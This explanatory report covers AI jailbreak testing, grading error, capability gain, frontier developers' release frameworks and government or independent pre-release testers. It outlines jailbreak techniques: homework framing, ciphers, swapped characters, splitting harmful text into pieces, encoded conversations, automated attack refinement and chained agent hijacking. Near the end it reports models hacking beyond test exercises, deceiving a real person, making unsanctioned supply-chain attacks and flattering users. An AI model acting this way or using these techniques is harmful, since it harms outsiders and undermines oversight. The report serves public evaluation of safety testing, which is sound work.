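Expert hours include labour, and UK AISI often reports them. Davies gives 5 hours for a jailbreak that enables biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a scorer needs a separate figure for each kind of harm. The hours also depend on what information the expert has. OpenAI showed UK AISI the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its monitoring model, and how its classifiers labelled each attempt. Real attackers have none of this, so they would probably need longer.

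### What "none found" shows

Finding nothing is still evidence, and there is a standard way to work out how much. Suppose that each attempt has the same chance p of success. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

If all n attempts at an attack fail, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After ten failures, the exact bound is about 26% (the rule gives 30% because it is rough for small n). After a thousand failures, the bound is 0.3%.

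FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak components, and none was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This implies, at 95% confidence, that at most about 0.3% of all possible combinations are universal. But the components can form more than 100 million combinations, so the search can't rule out 300,000 universal jailbreaks made from them.

The $14,200 figure comes from the same bound. FAR.AI gives the same figure for Grok 4.5 in biology, where the random search also found nothing. Because the number reflects how far FAR.AI searched, a model that would cost $15,000 to break gets the same entry as one that would cost $15 million.

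A larger problem is that real attackers don't choose their attempts at random. For example, a tester might try 1,000 random codes on a four-dial bicycle lock with 10,000 possible codes, fail to open it, and correctly conclude that at most 0.3% of codes work. But that estimate only applies to someone who learns nothing from failure. A thief who can feel each dial catch at the right digit needs at most 40 tries. Similarly, an attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt becomes more likely to succeed over time, and can also try ideas missing from the tester's collection.

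FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt in this way because they cost too much to run on every request. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* notes that Gleave says explicitly that this is not the hardest possible test.

Tests of GPT-5.5 show how much the omission can matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak with either kind of search. UK AISI had already found one in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request the testers had, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI may have blocked that technique before FAR.AI's test, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other.

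The two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol were closer together. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing so far, often within hours. OpenAI had worked to block the specific techniques before launch, but UK AISI expected that further testing would reveal similar ones. FAR.AI tested the model the following week and found no universal jailbreaks. On August 3, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had been used to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. They don't say who found it or when, so it could be one of UK AISI's. Either way, a zero in FAR.AI's table doesn't rule out that a skilled team could break the model within hours.

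FAR.AI's counts of zero still show that the two models resist low-effort attacks that work hundreds of times on competing models. When a developer reports that testers found nothing, a scorer should ask how many attempts they made, how they chose them, whether they could adapt, and how long they had.

### Who decides that an answer is harmful

FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, which produced too many answers for people to read, so it used a language model to grade them. An answer counted as a success if it substantially complied with the request, stayed on the subject, and contained at least half of the harmful details on a list prepared for that request.

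Five members of FAR.AI's testing team labelled 600 answers by hand to check the automated grading. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that weren't jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. In biology, they missed a third of the jailbreaks.

Misses on this scale make the 75% requirement much stricter than it looks. At the average error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, one that worked on every request would score about 67% and fail. These figures assume that the errors are evenly spread, which can't be true, because the same process passed ten biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the random search's failure to find universal biology jailbreaks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

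FAR.AI argues that the errors don't affect the ranking, since the graders missed similar shares of real jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. This is probably right about the two weaker developers. The check provides little evidence about the stronger ones, because its 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real jailbreaks for the graders to miss.

People disagree too, though less. Two testers independently labelled 120 of the answers, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80. Kappa is the share of possible agreement beyond chance that two people achieve:

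κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If half the answers were jailbreaks, a kappa of 0.80 would mean that the testers agreed on 90% of all answers. The first human label and the automated grade differed on 84 answers. Reviewers rechecked those answers blind and overturned the human label on 18 of them.

These testers were not weapons specialists. For technical requests, they judged whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to check, but nobody then checked it, so a detailed recipe that would not work could count as a success.

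FAR.AI had two experts rate each of the 180 technical requests on whether it made scientific sense, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual use, and whether someone could reword it to sound innocent. The experts mostly agreed about biology, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyberattacks. They partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, because the same materials and procedures have industrial and educational uses. If experts can't agree that a request is dangerous, they are unlikely to agree on the severity of a jailbreak that gets it answered.

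### What the attacker gains

To measure capability gain, testers need to know how well the jailbroken model performs a task and how well the attacker could have done the task without the model.

A jailbreak can make a model less capable, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using multiple-choice questions mainly about biology. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. The strongest jailbreak they tried lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe.

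Some jailbreaks evidently make models worse at longer tasks, but the best ones may not. In a preliminary experiment with an agent, Zhu and colleagues found that some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks for agents. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

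With blocking on, the same jailbreak initially succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. A scorer needs the 83.0% figure to judge what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed completely, and the 10.0% figure to judge how far they had failed.

The comparison also depends on the baseline. One of OpenAI's tests asks a model to predict which variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble properly. The score is a correlation with laboratory results, so 1 would be perfect. A simple method using a freely available protein model scores 0.288, GPT-5.5 scores 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.529. On this test, a jailbreak that gave full access to GPT-5.6 Sol would be a large gain over the free tool but almost no gain over a jailbroken GPT-5.5.

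Human baselines vary with the test. On troubleshooting questions in virology, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%, while 36 experts averaged 22.1%. On open-ended questions about published laboratory protocols, it scored 43.5%, below the 54% needed to place in the top fifth of 19 scientists. A scorer would conclude from the first test alone, but not from the second, that the model outperforms experts.

Comparisons with weaker models, like the one Anthropic made for the bypass that led to the export controls, are quicker and cheaper than tests with people. For the comparison to be fair, testers have to give every model the same tools, the same number of attempts and equally skilled prompting. They should also report success rates, because a weaker model that writes a working exploit once in 50 attempts is much less capable than a strong one that succeeds every time.

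The most direct way to measure how much a model helps people is a controlled trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts the same task with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Testers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Laboratory trials are also slow. OpenAI based its decision to treat GPT-5.6 as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats largely on question sets, and the models scored above its warning thresholds on three of them. OpenAI calls the decision precautionary and says further laboratory trials might change it.

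## How developers decide that a flaw does not block a release

AI companies publish their rules for accepting a risk in a safety framework, a policy that covers which risks the company tests for, what safeguards those risks require and who approves a release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework, nine of which had stated conditions for halting a release.

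Most safety frameworks start from what the model can do, whereas a software vendor's bug bar is based on the severity of a flaw. A developer can therefore follow its own framework and still release a model with a known jailbreak.

### From a red team's report to a launch

Suppose that ten days before a launch, a contracted tester gets a model to write a working attack on booking software that many hospitals use. The tester presents the request as a homework exercise, and this works in 3 of 20 attempts.

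The developer's staff first try to reproduce the result and decide how serious it is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, describes an internal plan for safety incidents. Under this plan, staff decide whether a report counts as an incident, determine its severity and notify the relevant teams. The framework doesn't give the severity levels or the criteria, so an outsider couldn't predict how OpenAI would rate the homework trick.

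Next, the developer looks for a fix. Anthropic (2026) describes a procedure, first outlined in 2024, for retraining its classifiers on a newly discovered jailbreak and retesting them. If staff can't do that immediately, they can change the model's prompting to reinforce the safety rules. A developer can also launch without the affected feature, restrict access to vetted customers or monitor for the jailbreak.

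If the homework trick still works on launch day, the safety framework helps determine whether the model can be released. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), reviewers first establish whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. A model reaches the "High" threshold for cybersecurity if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Below that threshold, the framework doesn't require any particular safeguard against hacking, so the trick can't block the launch under the framework.

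If the model is at High, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For each plausible route to that harm, it can rely on one or more of these arguments:

- Robustness: malicious users can't get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Usage monitoring: some may get help, but staff and software will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
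- Trust-based access: the people who can use the model won't misuse it in that way.

The homework trick undermines the robustness argument, but the team can still rely on monitoring. It might argue that anyone who used the trick against hospital after hospital would soon lose their account. The argument could hold even if the first hospital's system had already gone down, because the framework covers harm on a much larger scale. The team can therefore know about a jailbreak and still find the safeguards sufficient.

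Some updates can be released without a full capability assessment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for one before the first outside release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the improvement could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. An update that made the model easier to jailbreak but no more capable wouldn't meet that condition, although Google may revise its risk assessment after monitoring how people use the model.

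### Who signs off

The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework and the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8. Some of Google's entries come from its *Progress Report* (2026). OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework in August 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which makes a recommendation | In-house experts, who draft a Risk Report for other staff to criticise | Internal teams, with outside experts "as needed" |
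| Who decides | The CEO or somebody the CEO designates | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function"; a Launch Review forum approves model releases |
| Who can overrule | The board of directors | Nobody named for ordinary cases; the board and a separate trust must approve some reports | Not stated |
| What the board sees | A board committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports | The report, the staff feedback and the decision, after approval | Not stated for individual releases |
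| What the company publishes | Test results and the reasons for releasing major models | A Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions | Model cards and reports on tests under the framework |

OpenAI's chain of decision-making is the clearest of the three, and its Safety Advisory Group can't stop a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks the chair and can decide without the group's participation. The board can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't guarantee that the board will learn of each one before launch. OpenAI also tells the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which could discourage it from recommending a long delay.

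At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, ordinarily make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint some of the company's directors, learn of it afterward. However, the board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

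Anthropic doesn't publish these reports with each new model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one, but the full assessment of a flaw in a smaller release may come months later. The company shares the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. This gives the people who know most about a decision some way to challenge it, although they work for the company and may own shares in it.

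It is hard to tell who at Google can block a release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, points out that the framework doesn't identify who has that power or explain what happens when internal teams disagree. Google's progress report names the Launch Review forum but not its members. A council of senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, advises on long-term risks but has no stated role in individual releases.

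Publication can also come too late to inform users. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). None of the three companies promises in its framework to list the known flaws it has decided to accept, so a reader may learn that the safeguards are adequate overall without learning that the homework trick exists.

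### How large a harm has to be

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework* is much lower and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. A model could therefore pose a risk that OpenAI has to manage under the second document but not the first.

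Anthropic gives no figure for "catastrophic risk", which it uses to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Google sets thresholds for severe harm and for a lower level, significant harm, but according to the GovAI analysis it doesn't explain how the two differ in practice. More exact definitions might not make the assessments much more exact. In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data.

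Most of the harm that people worry about in other products falls below these thresholds. If a flaw let criminals defraud 50,000 people of $2,000 each, the total loss would be $100 million, a tenth of OpenAI's lower financial threshold and a tiny fraction of its higher one. A flaw that leads a chatbot to encourage one person's suicide falls even further below the thresholds. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over such deaths, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

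The narrow scope is deliberate. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) argues that the frameworks add scrutiny for harms that are very large, that existing tools don't already make possible, and that could happen too fast to reverse. Ordinary risk management is supposed to handle the rest. This division is sensible because a company can't convene its most senior people over every flaw, and all three developers have other policies for lesser harms. But the frameworks are the most detailed public account of how these companies approve a release, and a report that a model poses no severe risk under its developer's framework doesn't establish whether the model is safe for the people who use it.

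### Comparisons with rivals

Several capability thresholds measure a model against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools available in 2021. The baseline for Anthropic's threshold on new chemical and biological weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google's is a world without generative AI. A model can't fall below these thresholds just because competitors have caught up, whereas a jailbreak's rating on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale can drop for that reason.

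Competitors can still affect the later decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may count it in a release's favour if another public model is equally capable and has weaker protections. OpenAI may relax its own requirements if it confirms that a rival has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than Google's, but the minimum level of protection can still depend on what the least careful developer does.

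Competition also led Anthropic to drop its best-known commitment in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's earlier policy was to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause, but it now decides case by case.

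### GPT-4.1: a release without a system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the safety report it usually publishes with a major model. When asked about this, a spokesperson cited the *Preparedness Framework*, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. The framework covers releases that could plausibly reach a capability threshold and whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 statement that OpenAI would prioritise testing models more powerful than the current industry frontier.

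That same month, OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI kept that promise if GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. The decision not to publish depended on OpenAI's own classification of the model.

SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming, ran its own tests on a financial advice chatbot with 11 security rules, using more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as the older GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SplxAI had written the instructions for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 did better after SplxAI spent four to five hours rewriting them from scratch with OpenAI's guidance. But many businesses would have switched to the new model and kept their old instructions, since OpenAI was advertising it as a kind of successor.

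OpenAI may have been right that GPT-4.1 was far below a catastrophic threshold. SplxAI's findings concern a different risk, which mattered to any company deploying the model to customers. A short report comparing the model's safeguards with GPT-4o's would have helped those companies, even if it contained nothing about biological weapons. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether such models need testing, but he complained that OpenAI should have been clearer that it had backed away from an earlier commitment.

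### GPT-4o: testers' unease and a withdrawn update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said in a review the following week that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

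The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had only the testers' impression to weigh against the good results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem, because people often enjoy flattery and may rate a model higher for it. The testers' reaction was imprecise, but no one else in the process had noticed anything wrong.

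OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It said that problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if staff couldn't measure them exactly and user trials looked good. It also planned to have staff explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to let some users try new versions early and give feedback. These rules cover behaviour that the *Preparedness Framework* does not. The framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and a chatbot can be dangerously agreeable without being good at any of them, so the framework would not have stopped the update.

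### Astra: slowing down over cyber capabilities

The framework did affect OpenAI's plans in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. OpenAI had not rated any earlier model above "High".

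At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Its published guideline is to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Its response to Astra was more limited. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet new security requirements, set up isolated test environments, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, and that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House.

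It is debatable whether this was enough under the framework. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, though it had not found that it was. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating a model as over a threshold in that situation, as a precaution. If Astra counted as Critical, OpenAI could continue only if its new controls met a Critical standard, and the announcement doesn't state that they did.

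Later that month OpenAI went further and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that under the new rules, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that a security alert is false before the flagged process stops. OpenAI estimated that the extra monitoring would increase the computing needed for the work it covers by about 20%. By November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a public version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

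OpenAI lost time and computing, so the episode is good evidence that a voluntary framework can restrain a developer, but weaker evidence that it would do so whenever it should. OpenAI itself ran the tests, interpreted them and chose which work to pause. If it had concluded that Astra was safely below Critical, few people outside the company could have disputed that.

### Whether developers should have the last word

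Developers know more about their models than anyone else. They can study a model with its safeguards switched off, read the logs of past misuse and test planned fixes. An outsider who finds the homework trick may not know that a second classifier, due to go live the next day, blocks it. Google notes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis because the science is immature. This is a reason to leave room for judgement instead of holding every release to a fixed score.

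Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update three days after launching it, and announced its concerns about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion. An outside body that had to hold a hearing first would have been slower in both cases. A developer also has reason to consider both the harm from a flaw and the drawbacks of fixing it, because it has to make the repair and deal with customers when a safeguard blocks legitimate work.

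These are good reasons to let developers withdraw a model immediately, but less persuasive reasons to let them approve a release alone. There is usually time before a launch for someone else to review the evidence, and a developer can share what it knows while leaving the final decision to others. Waiting another week would have delayed the benefits of the GPT-4o update, but it would also have given OpenAI time to investigate the testers' unease.

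The main argument against letting developers make this decision is that they have the same conflict of interest as software vendors who approve their own releases. A CEO who delays a model loses sales and may fall behind a competitor. When the evidence is ambiguous, someone under that pressure may sincerely conclude that monitoring will be good enough. In April 2025, after reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said AI companies seemed to be cutting corners as they raced to release more advanced systems.

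Outsiders also can't see the criteria well enough to tell whether commercial pressure affected a decision. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk, and Google's must reduce it to "an acceptable level". Neither phrase specifies how often the homework trick would have to work before it blocked a launch. A company can also rewrite its framework when a commitment becomes inconvenient. Anthropic did this with its policy on pausing, although it made the change openly and explained its reasons.

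The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine AI companies for its Summer 2026 index, using evidence collected up to June 3. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The index found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked clear decision authority, numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

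The Future of Life Institute's index found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. Google could partly address this by publishing its decision procedure. OpenAI already states publicly that its leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute recommends removing that power. Removing it would have a limited effect while the same leadership appoints the group's members and decides each year whether to keep them.

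## What government and independent testers can do before a release

Developers often let outsiders attack a model before launch or review the evidence that it is safe. These testers regularly find flaws that the developer's staff missed or thought harmless. But with few exceptions, they can only advise. A developer that learns of a severe jailbreak from a tester can fix it or launch anyway, and can choose not to invite that tester again.

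### How a test works

A test usually starts with a voluntary agreement. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) describes memoranda that gave the US institute, since renamed CAISI, access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models before and after public release. By May 2026 CAISI also had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). UK AISI also depends on companies' cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it can't legally compel companies to share models, and that changing this would take legislation.

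The developer then decides how much to show the testers. At a minimum they get the product as a customer would see it. A tester in that position could discover that the homework trick works in 3 of 20 attempts, but not which safeguard stopped the other 17. In 2025 Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI far more:

- versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected
- prototypes of safeguards it had not yet launched
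- documents on the design of the safeguards, their known weaknesses and the specific requests they should block
- the score that the safety classifier gave to each attempt

With this access, testers can develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against one safeguard after another. They can use the classifier scores to see when a failed attempt came close. They can also use the unprotected version to measure capability gain.

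The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test by UK AISI's red team. When a model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and the model eventually supplied a list of materials and a recipe.

Testers with little time or information can't conclude much. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 through Anthropic's API, with a little additional information from the company. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tried, so the tasks were too easy to show the limits of its abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past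 trends and on what Anthropic had told it.

A developer can fill some of the gaps by answering testers' questions. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Such answers are useful, but they make part of the outside assessment depend on the developer's word.

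When testing ends, the testers report what they found and the developer decides what to do. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the developer doesn't have to wait for a fix before releasing the model. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol even though UK AISI expected to find more universal jailbreaks.

| Tester | Can it rate severity? | Can it publish the rating? | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
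| UK AISI | Yes, as advice | Yes in practice, including criticism of named models | No |
| CAISI | Yes, as advice | The companies announced its 2025 findings on their safeguards | Not by itself, though the White House has asked for limits |
| Independent evaluator, such as METR | Yes, as advice | Depends on the agreement, which may allow redactions or a veto | No |
| Contracted red team | Yes, for the developer | Only if the contract allows it | No |
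| Outside researcher | Yes, unofficially | Yes, unless bound by confidentiality terms | No |

### When the US government asks

CAISI has no veto, but the government it belongs to can pressure developers. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which CEO Sam Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

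People disagree about how voluntary this was. A US official said "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. But CNBC's sources, cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, said the administration was dictating which organisations got access. OpenAI received its request soon after the government put export controls on Anthropic's models, so it had good reason to think refusing would harm the company.

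In August the Trump administration met technology companies to finalise a pre-release security review for advanced models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the review covers only closed models, which stay under their developers' control, and not models with downloadable weights, which developers can't recall. The administration has declined to publish its security framework, though groups on the left and right have asked it to, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Without the text, outsiders can't tell how severe a flaw has to be before officials ask for a delay.

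### What the testers found in 2025

CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued testing afterwards. They got past the classifiers with ciphers and swapped characters, as well as the false note about human review. They also broke harmful text into innocent-looking pieces and scattered these through a longer passage. Later they built a program that automatically improved attacks and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

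One universal jailbreak encoded the harmful conversation so that Anthropic's usual detection methods didn't recognise it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of teaching its classifiers to spot that encoding, because an attacker could have invented another. The publisher with the spoiler-proof chatbot would face the same choice between blocking one letter code, which stops one reader, and using a classifier that can read whatever the model can read, which stops the whole approach.

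CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the redesign to the severity of the jailbreak, while Anthropic says it wanted to address the underlying class of vulnerability. These reasons are different because a mild flaw may reveal that the whole design is wrong, and a severe one may need only a small repair. Anthropic published no success rates or severity ratings for any of the findings, so outsiders can't tell how serious the jailbreak was.

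The US testers' work with OpenAI better illustrates how a second opinion can change a severity rating. They examined two new vulnerabilities that OpenAI's engineers had considered "useless" because existing safeguards seemed to make them impossible to exploit. The testers combined them with a known technique for hijacking an agent by corrupting the information it relies on, and the resulting attack took over another user's agent half the time. An attacker could then have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

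The engineers may have been right about each vulnerability by itself, but they wrongly assumed that an attacker would use them separately. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets a scorer raise the level for a jailbreak that combines with other unfixed findings, but only if the scorer notices the combination.

From May to August 2025, UK AISI worked with OpenAI on safeguards to stop people from using ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. ChatGPT agent launched in July and GPT-5 on August 7. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. The two sides used the tests to improve the safeguards, so the work was closer to joint engineering than to a pass-or-fail exam.

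GPT-5 also shows that outside testing means little unless people know what the testers were looking for. OpenAI reported over 9,000 hours of work by more than 400 external testers and experts. Microsoft, a business partner, said its red team found that the model had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. Within five days of the launch, SplxAI ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and scored the default version at 2.4% for security and 13.6% for safety. Its co-founder called the result "terrible", according to CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025).

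Both verdicts could be fair. OpenAI's campaigns prioritised subjects such as violent attack planning and biological weapons. SplxAI tested whether a business could safely use the model as delivered, and the model's scores improved significantly when it had better instructions. Both testers also had a commercial interest, since Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to its customers and SplxAI sells red-teaming.

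### A test that harmed outsiders

Removing safeguards for a test can be dangerous. In 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards and deliberately left the internet connected, which was their standard practice. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

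OpenAI's models misbehaved in UK AISI's tests too. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the testers hadn't told the models to stay off the internet and didn't know to what extent the models understood that their actions were real. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, UK AISI said it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person. UK AISI published a technical report in August and no longer gives models internet access by default in its tests.

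UK AISI published its account of the episode even though it was awkward for both the testers and the developers. In late September it also reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (planting malicious code in software that other people will install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. UK AISI depends on developers giving it access voluntarily, which gives it some reason to keep quiet about such findings, so these reports count in favour of its independence.

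### METR's second opinion on Anthropic

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about its own models. The most detailed one concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Such a flaw can do harm without anybody attacking the model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from its previous rating of very low. Anthropic argues mainly that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if it had.

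METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had said. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

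That last doubt makes a large difference to how reassuring a clean result is. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking that there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the company's tests never give a false alarm. If the tests would catch a high risk 90% of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%:

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

If the tests would catch it 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%. In both cases, the company can truthfully report that it found no sign of high risk.

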